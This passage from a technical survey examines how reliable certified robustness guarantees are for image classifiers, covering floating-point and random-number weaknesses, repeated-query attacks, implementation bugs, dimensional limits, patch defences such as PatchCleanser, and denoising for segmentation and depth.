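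Rounding also affects the measured size of a perturbation, so Jin and colleagues used two threat models. In the weak model, the perturbation's size, as computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, must be within the radius. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper limit on its true size must be within the radius.

| Target | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with many inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
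| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest of 45 | 23.2% | 0.16% |
| Small network, bound-propagation verifier | 2.6% | – |
| Small network, mixed-integer verifier | 15.8% | – |

These attacks worked on real test images and, for the digit classifiers, on normally trained models. But the errors can be tiny. In one example, the successful perturbation measured 333.6087764918924, just under the certified radius of 333.6087764918925 (both on the 0–255 scale).

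Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always work, because rounding errors can accumulate. In a linear model constructed to show this, with inputs in the billions, the error reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues instead propose interval arithmetic, the technique behind interval bound propagation, with every lower limit rounded down and every upper limit rounded up. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero, but they did not test it on neural networks.

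In neural networks, large violations seem to require an attacker who controls the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined three ordinarily trained networks and found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3 found no false certificates for the test images. Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and cancelled it in the next layer. The constant cancels almost perfectly in exact arithmetic but leaves large rounding errors in floating point. On CIFAR-10, at least 7.9% of the altered network's certificates were false, although its accuracy had fallen by less than two points. Murray's certifier avoids this by bounding the rounding error separately, and takes only milliseconds per image.

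Even the order of additions can matter. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) built a network that was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it handled one. Every verifier they tested missed some of the faults they planted. Interval arithmetic doesn't reliably catch such faults unless it follows the same order of additions as the deployed network.

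Rounding inside the network is less of a problem for smoothing. The base classifier can be any function, so the program counts the votes of the network as it runs, rounding included. However, the deployed system must run the same way, which is a good reason to certify and predict with the same hardware, numerical precision and batch size.

### Rounding when the noise is added

For smoothing, the more serious problem is rounding when noise is added to the image. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that the last digits of a noisy pixel can reveal its original value. Floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, so noise added to a black pixel can produce very finely spaced values there. Noise added to a pixel of 0.82 can't produce most of these values, because the sum has lost the finest digits. A base classifier can use this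 to distinguish two images whose noisy versions should overlap almost completely.

Voráček and Hein's simplest example uses a single-pixel image and a σ of 0.5. When the pixel's value is 0.82, the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to class 1, which certifies a radius of 1.26 with a simple confidence bound and 1.9 with the usual one. When the value is 0, well inside both radii, it assigns only 46% of the copies to class 1. They extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the classes merged into two. Their classifier had a certified radius of 3 on every image, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

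Nobody has found this fault in an ordinary network. Voráček and Hein certified normally trained CIFAR-10 networks with both the usual procedure and a sound one, and the certified accuracies in their main comparison differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. They worry that a company that knew the test images could commit fraud by building a model that recognises them and obtains false certificates, much as some carmakers programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests.

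The sound procedure relies on the 256 fixed colour levels of image files. It computes the probability of each rounded noise value in advance, with exact arithmetic, and draws whole-number noise from that table instead of adding noise to a pixel. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies.

Drawing new noise this way for every image makes a certificate take about three times as long on CIFAR-10 (31.7 seconds) and 15 times as long on ImageNet (129 seconds). Using the same noise for all images removes almost all the extra time. The guarantee for each certificate still holds, but failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise can make many certificates wrong at once.

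Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on smoothing itself, with success rates of up to 21%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. They object that the attack tried many candidates and accepted a bare majority for the wrong class, which can happen by chance in a small sample. The reported numbers support the objection, because the success rate fell from 21.1% to 4.8% when the number of noisy copies rose from 100 to 10,000, and more copies would not remove a rounding error.

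### Weak and tampered random numbers

Programs generate noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation whose output looks random. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) modified a widely used generator so that its "Gaussian" noise was lopsided or had the wrong spread, then used it to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images. With the most lopsided noise, 28% of the images that kept their label had a radius more than 1.5 times the correct one. The largest increase was 81-fold, but the correct radius in that case must have been at most 0.01, because no certificate can exceed 0.80 with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples. The subtlest versions of the two most effective attacks produced a radius more than 1.5 times the correct one for 7% to 9% of images.

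The ability of statistical tests to detect the tampering depended largely on the sample size. NIST publishes a set of 15 tests for random bits. Three of them (frequency, cumulative sums and runs) detected every modified generator in samples of a million bits. For the two subtlest versions, the pass rates on these three tests dropped clearly only above 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for them is 100 bits. The subtlest versions passed several other tests even with a million bits.

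Tests on the finished noise were also imperfect. With 5,000 samples, the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether numbers follow a bell curve, failed to detect one modified generator. With 100,000 samples, all six bell-curve tests in the study detected every modified generator, but one test also rejected the original generator.

This demonstrates sabotage, not that standard generators produce false certificates. The original generator and the default one in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, passed all the NIST tests. An attacker who can replace the generator can often change the reported radius directly. The threat is more realistic when the random numbers come from an outside supplier. Dahiya and colleagues point out that the US National Security Agency once got a compromised generator into a cryptographic standard.

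They also suggest that a malicious online classifier could use a diffusion model to remove the customer's noise and add its own. This alone wouldn't invalidate the certificate, because a service that denoises its input is just another base classifier. To invalidate it, the service would have to treat queries differently depending on earlier ones, which would break the assumption that the votes are independent.

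### A million certificates

At a failure probability of α = 0.001 per input, a million certified inputs should produce at most 1,000 false certificates on average. With 1,000 inputs, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 63%. A certificate is false when random sampling error makes its radius larger than the true vote shares support. The excess is usually small, and there may be no successful attack within the claimed radius.

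An operator who wants 99.9% confidence that all million certificates hold can set α to one in a billion. This reduces the radius for the earlier image with 99% of the votes only from 1.145 to about 1.13. The largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify falls from 3.81σ to about 3.53σ.

Repeating the procedure after a disappointing result is a subtler mistake because, as Voráček notes, the first attempt has already used up the permitted failure probability, α. Someone who certifies an image ten times and keeps the largest radius may have a failure probability of nearly 1% instead of 0.1%. Voráček's bounds for stopping early also solve this problem, because they divide α among the checks in advance. In one version, the program checks after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... samples, and the k-th check gets α/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to α, so sampling can continue for as long as necessary.

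### Attackers who can try again

Each prediction uses a new random vote, so the same image may get different labels each time. If each try gives the right label with probability p, all N tries do so with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, the chance that 100 tries are all right is only 37%. This matters when an attacker needs only one mistake, such as someone who uploads the same forbidden picture until a filter accepts it.

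*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by comparing ordinary smoothing with a version that uses the same noise for every prediction. As the attacker resubmitted each image more often, ordinary smoothing became less accurate than the fixed-noise version, even with 100 noisy copies per prediction.

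If the noise is fixed, an attacker who knows it can look for an image that fools those particular noisy copies. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only the vote over all possible noise. Lucas and colleagues found that a standard gradient attack did about equally well against both versions when each used at least five copies, but that may not hold for a stronger attack.

Using more copies is safer. Suppose an attacked image is still within its certified radius, but the right class gets only 60% of the votes on average and a single rival gets the rest. With 100 copies, the wrong class wins about 1.7% of the time, so an attacker with 100 tries has about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 copies, the wrong class wins less than once in ten billion tries. Allowing abstentions also helps. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues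 would return the wrong class less than once in ten million tries, though it would usually abstain.

### Mistakes to check for

Ordinary bugs can do far more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two bugs in a released certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks. One made the certifier compute far too small a Lipschitz constant for networks with very small weights in one layer. They prepared such a network for MNIST, and the certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified with a certified radius of 1.58. An attack within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Exploiting the bug took a specially prepared network, but an attacker could publish one for others to download.

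Approximations can also overstate the certified radius. Brau and colleagues warn that a common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and makes the radius too large.

Smoothing code is simpler, but programmers can easily add the noise at the wrong point or report the radius in the wrong units. The table lists the consequences of several such mistakes.

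| Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Computing the radius for colour values from −1 to 1 and reporting it for 0 to 1 | Radius twice too large |
| Adding noise after dividing colours by their standard deviation (about 0.225 on ImageNet), without converting the radius | Radius about 4.5 times too large |
| Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by copying pixels, adding noise afterwards, and reporting the radius for the small image | Radius seven times too large |
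| Restarting the random number generator for each of 100 batches of 1,000 copies | Only 1,000 different copies, which support at most 2.46σ, not 3.81σ |
| Choosing the winning class and measuring its share with the same sample | Failure probability up to 2α |
| Letting the network adjust to each batch, as some do during training | No valid certificate, because the votes affect one another |

The enlargement error arises because each original pixel becomes 49 copies, which makes a change to the small image seven times larger in ℓ2 norm. Adding the noise before enlarging the image fixes this. Programs often shrink large photographs before adding noise. This is valid, but the radius then applies to the shrunken image.

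Testing the program on a classifier whose decision boundary is known can expose the first three mistakes. For example, the classifier could label a CIFAR-10 image "bright" if its colour values average more than 0.5 on the 0–1 scale. An image with an average of 0.51 is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, from the boundary. A correct program should report a radius slightly below that, so a radius near 1.1 would point to an error in the colour scale.

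## Is there a ceiling on what noise-based certification can reach?

Better denoisers and repeated votes have more than doubled the certified accuracy of pretrained systems on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Such improvements can't continue indefinitely, because the noise itself causes part of the loss of accuracy.

### Noise erases what tells classes apart

Suppose there are only two possible clean images, equally common, from different classes and an ℓ2 distance of 2 apart. The best way to label a noisy copy is to choose the class of the nearer image, which is right with probability Φ(1/σ). No denoiser or classifier can do better on average, because the noisy copy contains no other evidence about the class. Using this probability as the vote share in the radius formula gives σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ(1/σ)) = 1 at every noise level, because the fall in vote share exactly cancels any increase in σ.

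With more alternative classes, extra noise reduces the certified radius. Suppose there are ten equally common clean images, all from different classes and all at a distance of 2 from each other. The table shows the best possible average vote share for the right class and the radius it would certify if the share were known exactly.

| σ | Two images: vote share | Two images: radius | Ten images: vote share | Ten images: radius |
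|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.997% | 1.0 | 99.97% | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 1.0 | 87.5% | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 1.0 | 47.9% | none |

At σ = 1.0, even a perfect denoiser and classifier could not give the right class a majority for all ten images.

Most photographs of different classes are much further apart than this, but some classes differ only in small details. If images of two bird species differ only in a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, by a tenth of the brightness range in every colour value, they are about 3.5 apart, and no smoothed classifier can label both correctly with certified radii above 1.75.

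It is unclear how much of the accuracy lost at high noise is unavoidable in this sense. Some of it is avoidable, because classifiers were more accurate on images denoised by the deterministic sampler EDM than on images denoised in one step.

### An ℓ2 radius covers little in the ℓ∞ norm

If each of an image's d colour values changes by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes below R/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.33/255, or a third of one colour level.

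A common ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet perturbations is 4/255. Covering every perturbation within that limit requires a certified ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet results above. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noise samples requires a σ of at least 1.6. In Shpilevskiy and colleagues' test at σ = 1.5, one-step denoising certified the correct class for only 38.4% of images, even at a radius of zero.

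An ℓ2 certificate of a given radius gives a stronger ℓ∞ guarantee on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ changes up to 2.3/255, so the 63.0% certified accuracy of diffusion denoised smoothing at that radius also holds against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255.

By the tightness theorem, the vote shares under Gaussian noise certify exactly an ℓ2 ball. If that ball has radius R in d dimensions, the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside it has radius R/√d, so a better conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ couldn't certify a larger ℓ∞ radius from the same vote shares.

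The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms belong to a family. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ, and it approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) gives the general rule that, for p of 2 or more, Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓp radius of

R / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. They were right about the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Yang, Duan and colleagues used noise spread evenly over a cube and certified 55% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at 4.0. The best earlier method had certified 48% and 14%. For ℓ2, none of the alternatives they tried beat Gaussian noise. For norms above ℓ2, three papers from 2020 proved that changing the noise can't remove the dependence on dimension.

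### What the impossibility theorems assume

The theorem of Yang and colleagues covers any noise, even noise that differs from image to image. It assumes two properties:

- **Robustness:** if any base classifier gives a class at least 1/2 + s of the votes at some input, that class keeps at least half of the votes at every input within a distance ε.
- **Accuracy:** for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares at the two inputs that differ by at least t.

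If s is small enough compared with t, the radius ε can be at most a constant times (s/t)^(1/4) / d^(1/2 − 1/p). For ℓ∞, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to distributions of noisy copies. The accuracy condition requires that changing each of d colour values by 1, one at a time, has a noticeable effect on the distribution. When all d changes are made at once with random signs, their effects add up roughly like perpendicular vectors, to about √d times the effect of one change, although the combined change still has ℓ∞ size 1. Dividing the combined change into steps too small to overturn a vote therefore takes about √d times as many steps as dividing a single change, so each step must be about √d times smaller in ℓ∞ size.

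How strong the noise must be is the subject of Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They require one kind of noise to work for every base classifier. Whenever the leading class is ahead by more than δ, no perturbation of size ε or less may change the prediction. The noise must then look almost the same after any permitted shift, or some base classifier could detect the shift and change its answer. The permitted ℓ∞ shifts form a cube whose corners are ε√d from its centre, and the noise must hide shifts of that length in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. The mean squared noise per colour value must therefore be at least

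ε² · d · (1 − δ) / (800δ²).

Blum and colleagues conclude that adding Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is nearly optimal. *Curse of Dimensionality* reaches a similar conclusion for two narrower families of noise: noise drawn independently for each colour value, and generalised Gaussian noise.

These theorems show how the limit grows with dimension, but they are much less informative about images of a given size. For an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 at 224 × 224 pixels and a lead of 50 percentage points, Blum and colleagues' formula requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.30. Gaussian noise would need 9.0, so the proof leaves open whether another kind of noise could work with a standard deviation up to 30 times smaller.

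Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition is quite demanding under the ℓ∞ norm, though they call it very mild. Two images that differ by the full brightness range in a single colour value are a distance of 1 apart, so even that difference must remain detectable after noise is added, although recognising objects rarely depends on one colour value.

A related bound also limits ℓ2 certificates, but for Gaussian noise the limit is about 5σ for images of any size. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes the general theorem, which limits the ℓ2 radius for any symmetric noise to 5/√d times a typical length of the noise vector. The paper infers that the radius diminishes as d grows, but for Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel.

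### Does higher resolution help?

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. In their example, noise with σ = 0.5 makes a hummingbird hard to recognise at 56 × 56 pixels but not at 224 × 224. To make this precise, they apply a smoothed classifier for small images to images twice as wide and high by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the large image can have twice as much noise as the small one without changing the classifier's votes, which doubles the certified ℓ2 radius.

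The number of colour values quadruples, so √d also doubles, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore does not by itself reduce ℓ∞ robustness. This is consistent with the theorems. The noise grows in proportion to √d, as Blum and colleagues' bound requires, and a change to one colour value becomes harder to detect, which Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition does not allow. Blum and colleagues also infer that the required noise will eventually obscure the useful information, but that doesn't follow when neighbouring pixels are largely redundant.

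The averaging argument also allows comparisons between results at different resolutions. In Chen and colleagues' test on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, diffusion denoised smoothing with a small classifier certified 30.7% at a radius of 0.5. If those images are 4 × 4 averages of 256 × 256 ones, the same system certifies 30.7% of the larger images at a radius of 2.0. Carlini and colleagues' system for full-sized images, which used a far larger classifier, certified 29.5% at that radius. The test images differed, but the extra pixels seem to have contributed little at this noise level.

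Covering an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1 at 224 × 224 pixels, 1.7 at 64 × 64 and 0.87 at 32 × 32. If an image's class is still recognizable at 32 × 32 pixels, a system can average the image down to that size and needs a radius of only 0.87. The argument of Cohen and colleagues therefore implies that the certified ℓ∞ radius need not shrink as resolution rises, but it grows only if the extra pixels help to identify the object through the noise.

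### Small and narrow regions shrink

Smoothing also changes the shape of each class's region of inputs. Where the boundary curves around a class, more than half of the noise around a boundary point lands outside the region, so the region shrinks. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a bounded region shrinks and eventually vanishes as σ rises, and found that narrow regions open at one end also shrink.

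The effect can be extreme in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, nearly every noise vector has an ℓ2 norm close to 13.9. Suppose the base classifier predicts a class only inside a ball of radius 13. At the centre, no change smaller than 13 can alter its prediction. But almost all noisy copies of that central image land outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the class.

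A denoiser can prevent much of this. Certification depends on the region that the denoiser and classifier together assign to the class, and this region grows if the denoiser moves noisy copies back towards clean images of that class. However, the denoiser can't recover a class that the noise has made indistinguishable from another.

Mohapatra and colleagues measured accuracy class by class for CIFAR-10 networks trained and smoothed at the same noise level.

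| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 |

At σ = 1.0, accuracy was 22% for cats and 68% for ships. Some classes are harder even without noise, and an ordinary network's accuracy in the same study ranged from 78% to 96% across classes. But that range widened from 18 percentage points to 52 as σ rose from zero to 1.0. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of shrinking regions from that of lost detail, which may matter more for cats than for ships.

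Training on noisy images doesn't necessarily help. Mohapatra and colleagues constructed a dataset on a line, with one class lying between a large group and a small, distant group of the other class. They proved that a classifier trained on noisy data from this set can have almost perfect accuracy on one class and almost none on the other. Published certified accuracies for pretrained systems are averages over all classes, so a similar imbalance could go unnoticed.

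### Noise that varies with the image

Choosing σ for each image, with low noise for images near a boundary and high noise for the rest, might ease several of these problems. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) showed that earlier attempts lacked valid guarantees because they ignored the risk, noted above, that a perturbation may change σ.

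Even a small difference in σ matters in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. At σ = 0.47, the norm is about 26.1. A base classifier could distinguish the two by norm alone and return a different class for each, so the worst-case decision boundary becomes a sphere instead of a flat surface.

Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much σ may vary between nearby images. If the top class has 99.9% of the votes at a CIFAR-10 image, that vote share can't certify any nearby image whose σ is below 95.3% of the original image's. On ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. These limits apply at a distance of almost zero and are stricter at any useful radius. Their own method stays within them, but its σ can hardly vary.

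*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids the problem by certifying the choice of σ as well. It has three steps:

1. A first smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, such as 0.5 and 1.0, and certifies a radius within which this choice can't change.
2. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ and certifies a radius for the label.
3. The system reports the smaller of the two radii. The failure probabilities add up, so each certificate gets half of α.

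Within the reported radius, every image receives the same σ, so the ordinary theorem applies to the label. Outside it, σ may change abruptly.

The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images certified using Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model and classifier, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The cascade is the one by Jeong and Shin described earlier.

| System | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
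|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 only | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 only | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing, off-the-shelf classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

The paper reports relative gains over the cascade of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which equal 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. A single σ of 0.5, with no fine-tuning, did better than either version of dual smoothing up to a radius of 1.5. The same was true on CIFAR-10, where the off-the-shelf version certified 41.3% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49.5% for a fixed σ of 0.5.

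Dual smoothing offers a wider range from one system. The fine-tuned version certifies some images at a radius of 2.0, which σ = 0.5 can't do, and has 18 points more clean accuracy than σ = 1.0. It took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

The first classifier is a bottleneck. It uses at least as much noise as the highest level on the list so that it doesn't limit the final radius. Its estimate of how much noise an image can tolerate is therefore based on copies that may already have too much.

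### Using more than the vote share

The tightness theorem and the result of Yang and colleagues both assume that the certificate uses only vote shares. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier, but the one algorithm they cite is about 100 times slower. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), double sampling, which also gathers votes under a second noise distribution, was the only proposal with a proof that it might overcome the dimension barrier.

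Delattre and colleagues certify a larger radius by using the base classifier's Lipschitz constant L, the most its class scores can change per unit of distance. In the worst case for ordinary smoothing, the classifier switches abruptly from one class to another at a flat boundary. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and L is known, the switch must take up a strip at least 1/L wide, so the scores change more gradually after averaging over noise. By a rough calculation, the radius grows about 17% for moderate vote shares when L = 4 and σ = 0.12. At σ = 0.5, the strip is narrow compared with the noise, and the gain is only about 1%.

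A proven value of L is hard to get. For a ResNet-110 trained with σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues estimated a local constant of 19, but multiplying the constants of the layers gives a guaranteed bound of nearly 10 billion. Their plotted radii use local estimates, which they say are approximations and not guarantees. For a network designed to have a small constant, the two figures were much closer, at 4.8 and 6. The approach therefore suits specially built networks better than pretrained ones.

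Their valid improvement for ordinary networks is to group unlikely classes, as described earlier, which typically reduces ImageNet's 1,000 classes to three to five groups. This tightens the bound on the runner-up class but does not exceed the limit set by the tightness theorem.

### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Another idea is to discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and count only the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed that the standard formula can then give false radii. If nine out of ten copies are discarded and 90% of the rest vote for one class, only 9% of all the copies voted for that class. A perturbation can also change how many copies are kept, as well as how they vote.

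Their simplest example has one-number inputs and noise with σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1, which count as votes for class 0, and copies above 1, which count for class 1. At an input of −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away, so that radius is too large. If the discarded copies are included in the total, the two classes get 18.4% and 13.6% of the copies, and the two-class formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

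The usual formula still holds if the filter keeps a convex set of inputs, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Images with all colour values between 0 and 1 form such a set, so a system could draw only noise that keeps the image in this range and still use the formula. A filter based on the classifier's confidence usually keeps a set with a more complicated shape.

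Khilji and colleagues tested a released CIFAR-10 classifier that kept only copies with confidence above 0.9. At a radius of 0.5, the incorrect calculation gave 60.1% certified accuracy. A valid calculation for the same classifier gave 32.0%, and smoothing without a filter gave 39.2%. In a sample of 128 images, they confirmed 12 label changes inside the radii that the incorrect calculation gave.

They also designed a filter whose surviving noise never spreads more widely than ordinary Gaussian noise in any direction, which allowed a stronger certificate based on the Rényi divergence. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set, this certificate correctly certified 892 at a radius of 0.2, compared with 725 when they used shares of all copies. Ordinary smoothing without the filter certified 948.

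## Do the guarantees extend to patches, other vision tasks and vision-language models?

A sticker on a road sign changes few pixels but can change them completely. Replacing a square of 32 × 32 pixels can amount to an ℓ2 change of 55, far more than any noise-based certificate above can cover, so patches need a different kind of proof. Smoothing can still help with other tasks, such as estimating depth or answering questions about a picture, but it is less obvious what to vote on when the output isn't one label from a fixed list.

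### Hiding the patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies image classifiers against an attacker who can put one square patch with any content anywhere in the image. The defender has to assume a maximum patch size. The method blanks out parts of the image with square masks instead of adding noise. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

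For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks per side, the masks start s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ pixels apart and are p + s − 1 pixels wide. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per side, the masks start 33 pixels apart and are 64 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the image.

To label an image, PatchCleanser takes up to three steps.

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
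2. Otherwise, go through the masks whose label differs from the most common one. Keep each of these in place and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting labels match the first mask's label, return it.
3. If no label passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

Certification uses a clean test image with a known label. The classifier must get the label right under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, this takes 666 passes through the network.

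Suppose a photograph of a dog passes this test and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask M hides the whole patch. With M in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier labels it "dog", and still does so when any second mask is added. None of the three steps can then return a wrong label:

- Step 1 needs all the labels to agree, and the label under M is "dog".
- Step 2 tries M as a second mask. The patch is then hidden, so the result is "dog", and no wrong label can match all the results.
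- Step 3 could return a wrong label only if that label were the most common one. But M would then be one of the masks checked in step 2, where "dog" would have passed.

The proof involves no sampling, so the certificate has no failure probability. But the proof assumes that the network always gives the same answer to the same masked image, and the batch-size effects described earlier could violate that assumption.

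### Results against patches

The table shows the ImageNet results for a vision transformer. Without any defence, it labels 84.8% of clean images correctly.

| Patch size, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 32.3% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 26.0% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 19.7% |

PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point, much less than smoothing does. Ordinary training images often contain partly hidden objects but not heavy noise. Earlier patch defences did worse mainly because most relied on networks that process small image regions separately, which limited their clean accuracy to about 55%.

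By default, Xiang and colleagues trained their classifiers on images with two 128 × 128 squares blanked out, so these figures don't come from strictly off-the-shelf models. The proof holds without this optional training.

Certified accuracy falls as the assumed patch grows, to 46.1% for 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for 112 × 112, a quarter of the image. For the larger patch, two masks together can hide almost two thirds of the image. Using fewer masks saves time, but each must be larger. With 36 masks, labelling an image takes 0.67 seconds on average. The fastest setting takes 0.08 seconds and certifies 44.3% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image.

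The same proof covers other patch shapes if the masks can hide them. Six mask shapes are enough for every rectangle that takes up at most 1% of the image, from long strips to squares. Covering all these rectangles lowered certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certifying against two patches of 1% each requires up to four masks at once, and certified accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% patch. The guarantee no longer applies if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed.

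*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give an image several labels. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains the classifier on masked images and keeps the method's certification procedure, so the proof still applies.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shortcut that is less secure. It uses a single round of masks, placed so that exactly k of them hide any possible patch. If the labels predicted under the masks disagree, the method returns a class that appears exactly k times, or the most common class if there is none. The paper reports certified accuracies up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. But an attacker might design a patch that leaves the correct label intact under one additional mask. The correct class would then appear k + 1 times, so the method could return a wrong class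 that is more common. The paper's theorems cover mask placement and don't rule this out.

PatchCleanser certifies clean test images, but a user may want a certificate for an incoming image that someone has already altered. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two-mask test can't provide one. Suppose the clean image would have passed the test, but a patch has changed the undefended classifier's answer. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, so the labels predicted under the masks can't all match the new one. PatchCleanser still returns the right label, but without a certificate. MRCert uses different tests for clean and patched images, with up to four masks at once, and reports 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet images with 16 × 16-pixel patches.

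### Segmentation, depth and retrieval

Many vision systems use a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and train a small extra network for each task. A denoiser in front of the encoder could protect all the tasks at once. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this reduces performance, using the encoder DINOv2 and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They tested a low and a high noise level, timesteps 10 and 396, which correspond to σ ≈ 0.02 and σ ≈ 1.0 if the model uses the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues.

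The table gives the results for clean images with the largest version of DINOv2.

| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise | Change at high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% | −14% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 76.9% | 77.0% | 63.2% | −18% |
| Retrieval, average precision | 88.9% | 88.6% | 66.5% | −25% |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 | +57% |

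Low noise barely reduced performance, and high noise reduced it least for classification. Classification requires identifying only the main object, while segmentation assigns a class to every pixel and depth estimation requires the distance to every visible surface. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture, and the segmentation was empty. Performance fell about as much with larger encoders as with smaller ones. The paper reports losses of up to 33% outside depth estimation, but those in its table of clean results don't exceed 27%.

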